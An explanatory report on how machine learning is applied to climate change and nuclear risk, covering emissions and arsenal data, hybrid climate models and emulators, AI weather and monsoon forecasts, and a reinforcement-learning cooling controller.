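# Using AI to Reduce the Risks of Climate Change and Nuclear Weapons, and the Conditions for Success

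## What could AI do about climate change and nuclear weapons?

Scientists, companies and governments now apply artificial intelligence to the dangers of climate change and nuclear war. Most of this work uses machine learning, which means fitting a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To build software that recognises missile silos in satellite photographs, for example, a programmer collects thousands of photographs, labels those that show silos, and lets an algorithm adjust the program until its answers match her labels. The photographs and labels are the training data. Most of these tools do one narrow task, unlike general-purpose chatbots.

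AI would need to help with climate change and nuclear weapons in different ways. Warming results from billions of decisions about fuel, land and machinery, and it slows only if many of them change. A nuclear war would begin with a decision by a handful of people, possibly within minutes and on wrong information, and the aim is to prevent that decision.

### Warming and emissions in 2026

The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), a news account of the latest Emissions Gap Report. In this annual report, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what governments have pledged with what the climate requires. UNEP finds that warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 and keep rising afterwards if current policies continue.

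Climate change counts as a possible global catastrophe mainly because some of its effects cannot be reversed. UNEP warns that each fraction of a degree, and each year above 1.5°C, raises the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets, frozen ground, ocean circulation and coral reefs (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. UNEP now considers it impossible to meet the 1.5°C target without first exceeding it by a clear margin. On the most favourable path its researchers assessed, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

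Greenhouse gas emissions have flattened, but nobody can yet show that they have peaked. UNEP estimates the 2025 total at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. That is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference well within the margin of error. Fossil fuel emissions rose, and the Mail & Guardian attributes part of the overall dip to less wildfire smoke that year.

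The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuels will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, a fall of 0.4%. It attributes the fall to the growth of solar and wind power and to the oil shock from the Iran conflict. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the projected total to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion the year before. The world can emit about 150 billion tonnes more before warming reaches 1.5°C, which will take less than four years at the present rate.

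UNEP's most favourable path requires emissions to fall 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, compared with 2025. If every country carried out its latest pledge in full, they would fall 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035. According to Lebanon24's *العالم أمام 4 سنوات حاسمة*, Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, concludes that the world now has enough scientific evidence but lacks political decisions. That is a serious reason not to expect much from better climate models alone, but it applies less to more basic information, such as which valve is leaking at a gas plant. A plant manager who learned that could act on it the same day.

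### Nuclear arsenals after New START

The United States and Russia hold more than 5,000 nuclear warheads each and China more than 600, according to estimates cited in Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. In a nuclear war, beyond the harm from the blasts, smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, dim the sun for years and ruin harvests in countries that had no part in the war. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, most of them from hunger. The figure depends heavily on how much soot the fires would lift, which modellers disagree about.

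For half a century, treaties restrained the long-range, or strategic, weapons of the two largest nuclear powers. The last of these treaties, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total. On-site inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving strategic weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* records.

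No binding agreement has replaced New START. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but let the deadline pass without answering, though Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, says he rejected the offer. The United States wants a treaty that includes China. According to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), American officials met Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February and planned a similar meeting with Chinese officials for the next day. China, however, refuses to negotiate over the size of its arsenal while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger.

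The presidents of Russia, China and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four short points. In the point on nuclear weapons, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration sets no ceilings or timetable and includes no means of verification. It also does not mention artificial intelligence in nuclear arsenals, although eight days earlier The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict it. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported that, the day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for expecting formal bilateral or trilateral talks.

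The United States and Russia still carry out risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, such as giving advance notice of certain missile launches, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, also remains in force. But neither limits how many warheads the large powers deploy. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that the deployed arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded their existing missiles, submarines and bombers to the maximum. It considers a full build-up highly unlikely but a gradual one possible.

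Uncertainty about the other side's forces could feed a nuclear build-up. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, explains how in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026). Without inspections, intelligence analysts replace a narrow estimate of those forces with a wide range, and cautious commanders then ask for more weapons. In principle, a machine-learning tool that narrows the range might weaken the case for more weapons.

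How much AI could help depends on the difference between monitoring and verification. Monitoring is collecting information about what a state, company or site is doing. Verification is judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether a party is keeping an agreement. In its 2024 compliance report, the US State Department concluded that Russia had probably been close to the New START warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number for part of it. Inspectors had no access, so the evidence came from satellites and other American sensors. Better image analysis might have reduced the uncertainty about whether Russia exceeded the limit. Since the New START limit ended in February 2026, analysts can still monitor Russia's strategic forces, but they have no agreement on numbers to verify.

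### The four jobs

Machine learning does four jobs in these two fields: it measures, predicts, optimises and discovers.

Measuring means turning raw sensor readings into a description of current conditions. Methane, a strong greenhouse gas, absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight, so a leak slightly dims those wavelengths in the light that a satellite records. A model trained on many images with and without this dimming can outline the plume and estimate its size. Most uses of AI to reduce nuclear risk are also measurement, such as counting missile launchers in photographs.

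A predictive model estimates something that has not happened yet. For example, a model fitted to decades of weather records can use today's temperatures, pressures and winds to predict tomorrow's. Forecasters can usually check the prediction against the actual weather within days. Errors in a climate projection to 2100 are much harder to find, because the outcome won't be known for decades.

Optimising means using forecasts to choose between options. In a large office building, a program can estimate how each possible cooling setting would affect room temperature and electricity use, then pick the one that uses the least power while keeping the rooms comfortable. The software often carries out the decision itself.

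There are far more candidate compounds for a better battery material than any laboratory could test. An AI model fitted to the properties of known compounds can rank the untested ones, so that the laboratory starts with the most promising. The rankings are only predictions, so the laboratory still has to make the materials and measure them.

### How often the model is right

Two numbers describe the reliability of any system that raises alarms. The detection rate is the share of real events that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. An operator who lowers the threshold for an alarm to catch more real events will also get more false alarms.

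Even good values can mislead when the event is rare. Suppose that 10,000 satellite images include 10 that show a real leak, and that a model has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 leaks. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless images. An analyst who opens a flagged image therefore has roughly a 1 in 12 chance of finding a leak. In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are real, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

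*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A false alarm about a leak wastes some time. The same arithmetic applies to a system that looks for signs of a nuclear attack. Such attacks are so rare that almost any false alarm rate above zero would make nearly every alarm false.

Both rates hold only for inputs like those in the test that produced them. The measured accuracy no longer applies to inputs that differ from the training data, which are called out-of-distribution. A model that learned to find missile launchers in summer photographs of desert may fail on snow, and its output may not show that it has failed. A warming climate produces out-of-distribution inputs because it brings conditions that no weather record contains. A military that wants to hide its launchers will create such inputs on purpose, with camouflage and decoys.

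### From data to lower risk

An accurate model output does not reduce risk by itself. In every application, data must produce an output, the output must inform human judgement, and that judgement must lead to action that lowers risk. In a few cases, such as the cooling system, engineers make this judgement in advance, when they decide what the software may do by itself.

A gas leak at a remote compressor station can continue if any step in detecting, reporting or repairing it fails. Cloud may hide the site when the satellite passes, or the AI model may miss the plume. An analyst who has seen eleven false alarms that morning may dismiss a real one. If she does write to the company, the message may go to someone with no budget for repairs. Even if a crew comes, the seal they fit may fail within a week.

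A hypothetical example shows how getting companies to repair more leaks could help more than improving the model. Of 100 leaks, the satellite gets a clear view of 50, the model flags 45, analysts report 40 to the companies, and the companies repair 4. If the model flagged all 50 and the other rates stayed the same, the number of repairs would rise to between 4 and 5. If the companies instead repaired half of the leaks that analysts reported, they would repair 20 with the same software.

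Nuclear weapons pose an additional hazard because a hasty action can be far worse than none. Just Security's *What Lies Ahead for Nuclear Technology and Security in 2026* (2026) describes both the attractions of AI tools that advise commanders, chiefly faster analysis and pattern recognition, and their dangers. People tend to trust a machine's answer too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. They may be unable to see how the model reached that answer, and in a crisis the tool may amplify their worst assumptions. Success often means that someone receives information, believes it and holds back. The United States and Russia keep centres staffed around the clock to exchange such information. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, American officials used theirs on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that the sudden change in US defensive posture was not aimed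 at Russia.

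## Can machine learning improve climate models and weather warnings?

A climate model is a program that calculates how the atmosphere and ocean move, warm and cool. It divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores one value each for temperature, humidity, pressure and wind in every cell. It uses the laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy to calculate how these values change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it has simulated decades. Governments use the results to judge how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, and engineers use them to decide how high to build sea walls.

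### Clouds smaller than a grid cell

The grid cells of a typical global model are about 100 kilometres wide, while a small cumulus cloud may be one kilometre wide. If the average relative humidity in a cell is 90%, a calculation from that average would leave the whole cell clear, because cloud forms at about 100%. In the real atmosphere, some parts of that area would be humid enough for cloud. Clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, so leaving them out also makes the modelled temperature wrong.

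Modellers correct for this with a parameterisation, a formula that estimates the combined effect of small processes from the cell averages. Such a formula might assign 40% cloud cover to a cell at 90% humidity. Rain, turbulence and radiation need similar formulas. Modellers adjust the constants, largely by hand, until the simulated climate resembles the recorded one. Teams choose different formulas, and their projections differ. Mark Zelinka and colleagues compared 27 models in *Geophysical Research Letters* in 2020 and found that the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, and that clouds accounted for much of the spread.

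Smaller cells would make some of these formulas unnecessary, but halving the width of the cells requires about eight times as much computing, because it quadruples the number of columns and the program must take time steps half as long to remain stable. Shrinking the cells from 100 kilometres wide to one kilometre requires a million times as much computing. X-SHiELD, an American model with cells about three kilometres wide, simulates 19 days of weather per day on 13,824 processor cores. At that speed, a single run from now to 2100 would take almost four years.

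### A solver with a learned correction

A hybrid climate model still solves the large-scale equations, but it replaces the hand-written formulas with a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In symbols,

d*x*/d*t* = *D*(*x*) + *N*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*, *F*).

Here *x* is the state of the atmosphere and *D* is the rate of change that the solver computes from the equations of motion. *N* is the learned correction, θ stands for the network's weights, and *F* for outside conditions such as sunlight and sea surface temperature. If wind brings cold air into a cell while a cloud releases heat there, *D* might be −0.3°C per hour and *N* +0.1°C per hour. The cell then cools by 0.2°C per hour.

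The best-known hybrid is Google's NeuralGCM, which Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) present in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*. Its network takes in one vertical column of air at a time and uses the same weights for every column on Earth. The solver handles all movement of air between columns. Training goes as follows:

1. Engineers load the state of the atmosphere at some past moment from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical forecasting model.
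2. The hybrid model runs forward six hours, adding the solver's and the network's contributions at each step.
3. A program compares the result with ERA5 for that later moment and computes the loss, a single number that grows with the error. NeuralGCM's loss also penalises blurred patterns and persistent bias.
4. The program works backwards through the whole run, solver included, to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
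5. The process repeats from many other dates, and the engineers gradually lengthen the runs, to as much as five days.

Developers of earlier hybrids trained the network separately, then connected it to a solver. The network's small errors then altered the winds and temperatures it received as its next inputs, and the simulation could drift or crash. Training both parts together adjusts the weights to reduce errors that build up this way.

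Kochkov and colleagues trained versions of NeuralGCM with grid spacings of 2.8°, 1.4° and 0.7°. The 1.4° version, with cells about 140 kilometres wide, simulates 70,000 days, or about 190 years, in 24 hours on one of Google's AI chips. Much of this speed comes from the coarse grid, which reduced accuracy only a little in the tests. NeuralGCM's typical error in the amount of water vapour above each point in 2020 was 1.09 millimetres, compared with 1.74 for X-SHiELD and 1.36 for assuming an average year. The comparison somewhat favours NeuralGCM, because it was both trained on ERA5 and tested against it.

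Long runs were less reliable. The team started 37 simulations of 40 years each with the 2.8° version, and 22 stayed stable to the end. Those 22 closely followed the recorded rise in global temperature, but the team had given the model historical sea surface temperatures, which already contain much of the warming.

Five-day training runs also teach the network little about processes that barely affect this week's weather but matter greatly over a century, such as how clouds respond to warming. The Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA), an American project, therefore adjusts its hybrid until long-run statistics, such as average cloud cover, match satellite records. In the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) regard these statistics as the appropriate target for climate prediction. The review's authors include developers of CliMA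 and several other models.

### Emulators without a solver

An emulator is a fast learned model that imitates the output of a slow physical simulation. A full emulator of the atmosphere has no solver, and the network alone produces the next state from the present one:

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *G*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*(*t*), *F*(*t*)).

The network's time step Δ*t* can be six hours, whereas a solver would need steps of minutes. But the network must learn even the movement of air from examples, and it is not guaranteed to conserve energy unless its developers build that in.

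The Allen Institute for AI develops a family of such emulators called ACE. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes one version trained on ERA5 and another trained on SHiELD, a physical model with cells about 100 kilometres wide. ACE2 has a 1° grid and eight vertical layers. It simulates about 1,500 years per day and uses about one seven-hundredth of the energy that SHiELD needs. Its error for water vapour in 2020 was 1.05 millimetres, practically the same as NeuralGCM's, and it remained stable through a 1,000-year run. It conserves dry air and moisture exactly, but not energy.

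The emulator ACE2 takes sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide as inputs. The two rise together in the historical record, so the training data provide little basis for separating their effects. To test whether ACE2 had separated them, Watt-Meyer and colleagues let the sea warm as recorded but held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level. The air near the ground should still have warmed, because a warmer ocean heats the air above it and winds carry that heat over land. Much of this warming disappeared in ACE2, because the emulator had reproduced the historical trend partly by linking carbon dioxide directly to warming that actually reaches the air through the sea.

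Removing carbon dioxide from the inputs creates the opposite problem. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) compared several AI models trained on 1979 to 2014 and tested on 2015 to 2024. Its organisers excluded carbon dioxide because they feared overfitting (*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, 2026). A modified ACE2 then failed to reproduce the warming trend from sea temperatures alone. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to the missing input, since the earlier version had reproduced the trend. Yet the emulator should not have needed that input, because a physical model warms when its ocean warms, even with carbon dioxide held at its pre-industrial level (*Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, 2026).

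More varied training data can help emulators separate the effects of sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide. For *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026), the ACE team ran the physical model SHiELD with recorded sea temperatures but with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, a combination that has never occurred. The team can check an emulator's results against this run. The latest emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, is also trained on simulations in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide vary independently. Beucler and colleagues report that it separates the two effects better than its two predecessors, with roughly 25% fewer training samples than either.

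One of those predecessors, ACE2-SOM, worked well between the climates it was trained on but failed beyond them. Its developers trained it on simulated climates with present-day, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. It correctly reproduced a climate with tripled carbon dioxide, including the frequency of extreme rainfall. But all its training climates had already settled. When the developers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the emulated atmosphere gained extra heat that had no source, reaching its final temperature within about 90 days while the ocean beneath it was still slowly warming.

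All these versions need a representation of the ocean. SamudrACE couples ACE2 to Samudra, an emulator of the full depth of the ocean, and simulates about 1,500 years per day on one chip. It was trained on a 200-year simulation of the pre-industrial climate and reproduces that climate's averages well, although its El Niño events recur too regularly, about every three years. The developers' next task is to make it respond to rising greenhouse gases.

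### A future climate is out-of-distribution

The main objection to learned climate models is that their accuracy on past weather may not carry over to a warmer world. For example, a network might learn from tropical seas of up to 31°C that warmer water brings more storm clouds. In a world 4°C warmer, the warmest of those seas would be 35°C. The network's fitted curve may rise, flatten or fall at that temperature without changing its score on the training data. Watt-Meyer and colleagues accept this objection for their own model, ACE2, which they do not expect to simulate a doubling of carbon dioxide properly.

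Hybrid models partly solve the problem of simulating unfamiliar climates. The physical laws in their solver hold in any climate, but their learned component can still fail in conditions unlike its training data. When Kochkov and colleagues raised the sea surface temperature by 1 or 2°C in NeuralGCM, a hybrid model, it showed some of the expected responses to warming. At 4°C, its response was wrong and the simulated climate drifted.

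CliMA's developers argue that some learned parts can be trusted more than others. Their model uses observations from many latitudes and altitudes to learn how snow behaves. A mountain valley that loses its reliable snow will resemble a lower valley today, so the training data may already cover its future. This argument is plausible for snow, but it doesn't work for the atmosphere's response to more carbon dioxide, because no place on Earth has twice the present concentration.

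Developers can also train on simulations of hotter worlds, as the ACE team does. This adds the future climate to the training data, but only as a physical model predicts it. If SHiELD's clouds respond wrongly to warming, a perfect emulator of SHiELD will too. Physical models have a similar problem, since modellers tuned their cloud formulas to the present climate and cannot check them against a future one. But a short formula based on physics can go wrong in fewer ways than a network with millions of weights.

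In *No Epoch Like the Present* (May 2026), Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues systematically tested how badly learned models degrade in conditions they weren't trained on. They used ClimSim, a standard training set for the learned part of hybrid models. ClimSim comes from a ten-year simulation of an unchanging climate, so it contains no warming to test against, and the team used the seasons instead. They trained each network on one season in one region, such as winter in the northern mid-latitudes, and then tested it on the other three seasons. Seven network designs, four seasons, four regions and three repetitions gave 336 trained models and 1,008 tests on unfamiliar seasons.

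Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so a higher error in summer need not mean that a winter-trained network generalises badly. The team therefore divided its error by that of a network trained on summer:

*e*(winter, summer) = error in summer of the winter-trained network / error in summer of the summer-trained network.

A ratio of 1 means that the change of season did no harm. The ratio tended to rise as the two seasons became less alike, across regions, output variables and network designs.

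How far this result applies to global warming depends on whether a change of season resembles a change of climate. To check, the team trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall from ERA5. The designs that performed best on a new season also tended to perform best when trained on 1979 to 1988 and tested on 2019 to 2025. This relationship was statistically significant in three of four regions.

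Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training data. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, because they tested learned components for small-scale processes and did not test NeuralGCM or ACE2. A network trained only on winter also has a harder task than a real climate model, which is trained on every season. The result is better evidence that errors grow as conditions depart from the training data than of how large those errors will be in 2100.

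The same study also supports keeping some physics. A simple physical formula for the radiation reaching the ground, with 38 adjustable constants, lost the least accuracy in unfamiliar seasons but was the least accurate in familiar ones. Separate networks for clear and cloudy skies, each given only the relevant inputs, were more accurate than the formula in familiar seasons and lost less accuracy than ordinary networks in unfamiliar ones.

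Emulators can also be tested on past climates. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (Subel and Zanna, August 2026) describes an ocean emulator, based on Samudra, that was trained on about 290 years of simulated pre-industrial climate. Subel and Zanna then gave it the winds, surface heating and sunlight of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when differences in Earth's orbit changed the strength of the seasons. They judged its output against a physical model's simulation of the same period.

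This test was deliberately easy because the mid-Holocene was a new combination of mostly familiar conditions. In any region, at most 0.01% of its temperature and salinity values lay outside the range of the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of warming.

The emulator reproduced seasonal changes well. In the tropical Pacific, the correlation between the predicted and correct changes in the seasonal cycle of surface temperature was 0.84, where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 an unrelated one. Over the top 500 metres of the Pacific, the correlation was 0.87, though the predicted changes were only about two-thirds as strong as the correct ones. A network given the surface conditions but not the ocean's previous state reached only 0.27, so the emulator had learned something about how the ocean itself behaves.

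The emulator did much worse on slow changes. After 150 simulated years, the correlation for the change in average temperature was 0.37 in the top 200 metres of the world's oceans and 0.01 between 200 and 1,000 metres. It missed a broad cooling that builds up over decades. Longer training did not reliably help, because lower error on the usual short-range score was not associated with a better response to the new climate. This matters for warming projections because the deep ocean absorbs much of the extra heat and so determines how fast the surface warms.

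### What emulators are good for

Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* that a model has value only for a particular purpose. An emulator that cannot project the climate of 2100 by itself may still be the best tool for studying rare storms in a climate that a physical model has already simulated.

Such a study needs a large ensemble, a set of simulations that differ only in their starting conditions. Weather is chaotic, so the runs soon diverge, and together they show the range of what could happen in the same climate. Suppose a city planner wants to know how much rain falls in a storm that occurs once in 1,000 years. A single 50-year simulation will probably not contain one. At 1,500 simulated years per day, ACE2 could produce 10,000 years in a week, with about ten such storms. Beucler and colleagues report that SHiELD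 is about 130 times slower, so it would need more than two years. The planner could then estimate the rainfall from about ten storms instead of one or two, although ACE2's storms are only as realistic as those in its training data.

Large ensembles also help researchers separate the effect of greenhouse gases from chance. If 100 runs with the same emissions produce rainfall trends from −5% to +15% in one region, a single run showing +12% is weak evidence that the emissions increase rainfall there. Emulators can also estimate climates between those already simulated, as ACE2-SOM did for tripled carbon dioxide.

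They are a poor basis for estimating how much the world will warm or for predicting the effects of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Reflecting sunlight would change the relationship between temperature and carbon dioxide in a way that no record contains. They are weakest on the irreversible changes that could make climate change catastrophic. SamudrACE reproduces the natural ups and downs of the Atlantic's overturning circulation in a pre-industrial climate, but this does not show that it could predict a collapse in a warmer one.

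Few researchers have used emulators even for the purposes they suit. Schmidt and colleagues classified the 60 papers that had cited the ACE2 emulator by 15 June 2026 and found only two that used it in a concrete application to produce new knowledge. They blame a split between machine-learning researchers, who compete on standard scores, and climate scientists, who start from a question and prefer models whose faults they know.

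### Weather forecasts can be checked every day

AI has advanced much faster in weather forecasting than in climate projection because developers can check a weather forecast within days. They can measure a global model's errors on hundreds of forecasts a year, for thousands of places, and retrain it.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to national weather services, put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into daily operation alongside its physical model on 25 February 2025. On 1 July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which produces many possible forecasts to estimate probabilities. According to the Centre, AIFS outperforms the physical model by up to 20% on some measures and uses about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast. AIFS has a coarser grid, with cells about 28 kilometres wide, compared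 with 9 kilometres for the physical model. Electricity companies can use such forecasts to anticipate wind and solar output.

AIFS still depends on the physical model. It was trained on ERA5, which a physical model helped to produce, and each of its forecasts starts from an estimate of the current weather that the Centre makes by feeding observations into its physical model. Beucler and colleagues warn that if physical modelling deteriorated, the AI forecasts would lose their training data, their starting points and the standard against which forecasters judge them.

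A model can also be accurate on average but perform poorly on the days that matter most. Many AI models learn by minimising the average squared error. If a storm may strike either of two towns, the forecast with the lowest expected error puts a weaker storm over both. Ensemble models such as the newer AIFS reduce this blurring by producing separate forecasts, some with the storm over one town and some over the other. But they do not make up for training data that contains no event as extreme as the one being forecast.

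In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the European Centre's physical model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physical model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and for heat the underestimate grew with the margin by which the old record was broken. The study did not include AIFS, which may perform differently on records, though it was trained on much the same historical data.

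An AI weather model may be able to forecast an event that is new to one region if similar events have happened elsewhere. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with hurricanes in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They removed every strong tropical cyclone from a model's training data, and the retrained model could not forecast the strongest storms and underestimated their strength. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from those in other basins. A heatwave hotter than any before it in a similar setting anywhere on Earth would be harder to forecast, and warming makes such heatwaves more common.

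Warning services have a strong reason to keep running physical models beside the AI ones, because a false sense of safety before a record heatwave could lead to more deaths than slightly better forecasts on ordinary days would prevent. Correcting AI forecasts for particular hazards can also help. Beucler and colleagues describe how AI models predicted the path of Typhoon Saola in 2023 fairly well for the first few days but misjudged its strength. A small additional model recovered much of the missing accuracy by estimating the maximum wind from the surrounding conditions in the AI forecast.

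### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Many Indian farmers have no irrigation and sow when the summer monsoon arrives. If a farmer sows after the first showers and two dry weeks follow, her seedlings may die, forcing her to buy more seed. If she waits too long, she loses part of the growing season. A forecast of when lasting rain will begin in her district is therefore more useful to her than a slightly more accurate temperature forecast for tomorrow.

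In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent AI-based forecasts of when local rains would start to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Researchers led from the University of Chicago tested AI models on past monsoons and combined two of them, Google's NeuralGCM and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with 125 years of Indian rainfall records. The forecasts gave probabilities for the start of the rains up to four weeks ahead. The ministry sent them by text message in five languages through its existing service for farmers.

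In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), Rajat Masiwal, Colin Aitken and colleagues defined the monsoon's onset in a way that helps farmers decide when to sow, then tested whether the models could predict it in years outside their training data. They found that the models had useful skill weeks in advance. The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached southern India early and then stopped advancing for weeks. A farmer who relied on the early start might have sown just before the dry spell. Masiwal and colleagues report that the models predicted the pause in the monsoon, but one season is too few to establish how reliable the forecasts are.

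The ministry later surveyed farmers by telephone in two of the states, Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. Between 31% and 52% said they had changed their planting decisions after receiving the forecasts, mostly how they prepared the land and when they sowed. The answers are self-reported, and the survey cannot show what the farmers would have done without the messages. It also did not measure harvests or incomes.

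An earlier randomised trial, which used a different forecast, gives better evidence that monsoon forecasts can change farmers' decisions. In the trial, reported in 2024, Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues studied 250 villages in the state of Telangana and offered forecasts of the monsoon's onset in some of them. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who learned that the rains would come earlier spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs. The forecast was useful because it arrived before sowing, when farmers could still change how they used their land and money.

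## How does machine learning save energy in buildings, factories and power grids?

Cooling plants and power grids need new settings every few minutes, so their operators leave many of the decisions to software. The software forecasts demand or supply, chooses the cheapest action within safety limits, measures the result, updates its model with that measurement, and then repeats the process.

### A cooling controller, step by step

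Many large buildings use a chiller plant for cooling. Its chillers, which work like very large refrigerators, cool water, which pumps send around the building to absorb heat. A second loop of water carries this heat to outdoor cooling towers, where evaporation removes it. Engineers usually write fixed rules that set which machines run and how hard.

The most energy-efficient way to run the cooling plant changes with the weather and the demand for cooling. Running the cooling towers harder uses more electricity but supplies colder water to the chillers, so the chillers use less. Running two chillers instead of one may use more power when demand is low but less when it is high. It is difficult to write rules that handle every combination of these conditions well.

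Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that DeepMind and Google tested at two plants with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-management systems. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the measured results of its own actions. Every five minutes it goes through these steps:

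1. The controller reads 50 measurements, including temperatures, water flow and which machines are on.
2. It generates about 100,000 combinations of the 12 settings it may change, such as target water temperatures and which machines run. Every combination must obey 59 limits on the settings themselves.
3. A group of neural networks predicts how each combination would affect energy use and 24 measured conditions that should also stay within limits.
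4. The controller discards every combination that might break one of those 24 limits.
5. From the rest, it usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use. Occasionally it tries one whose effect is less certain, to collect more informative data.
6. The building's ordinary control system checks the choice and can change it before any machine responds. This system can also switch back to the old rules.

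The safety margin in step 4 depends on how much the networks disagree. For an upper limit, the controller keeps combination *a* only if

μ(*a*) + *k*σ(*a*) ≤ *u*.

Here μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread of their predictions, *u* is the limit, and *k* sets the degree of caution. Suppose the water leaving the plant must not exceed 8°C. If the networks predict 7.6°C on average with a spread of 0.3°C, and *k* is 2, the sum is 8.2°C and the controller discards the combination.

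The software always stays within the limits on settings because it can check them before it acts, but it keeps temperatures and flows within their limits only if its predictions are right. In one of the trials, the controller stayed within these limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did.

The engineers retrained the networks every day, but records from before the trial were of limited use because the old rules had kept many settings constant. A network trained on those records could predict energy use accurately from the weather and the demand for cooling without using the settings, which would make it useless for choosing between them. The engineers found this fault by changing one input, such as a chiller's target temperature, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed by a plausible amount.

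### Savings in field trials

In 2016 Google reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40%. If a data centre used 10% of its electricity for cooling, this would save 4% of its total electricity. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

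The commercial trials by Luo and colleagues had a stronger design. The learned controller and Trane's rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The team left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one plant and 13% less at the other. The team had tuned Trane's rules beforehand, so an ordinary plant might save more.

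The companies that developed the system reported both figures themselves. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines ran near full capacity and the controller had fewer choices. The trials did not cover a full year, so the annual saving could be lower. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

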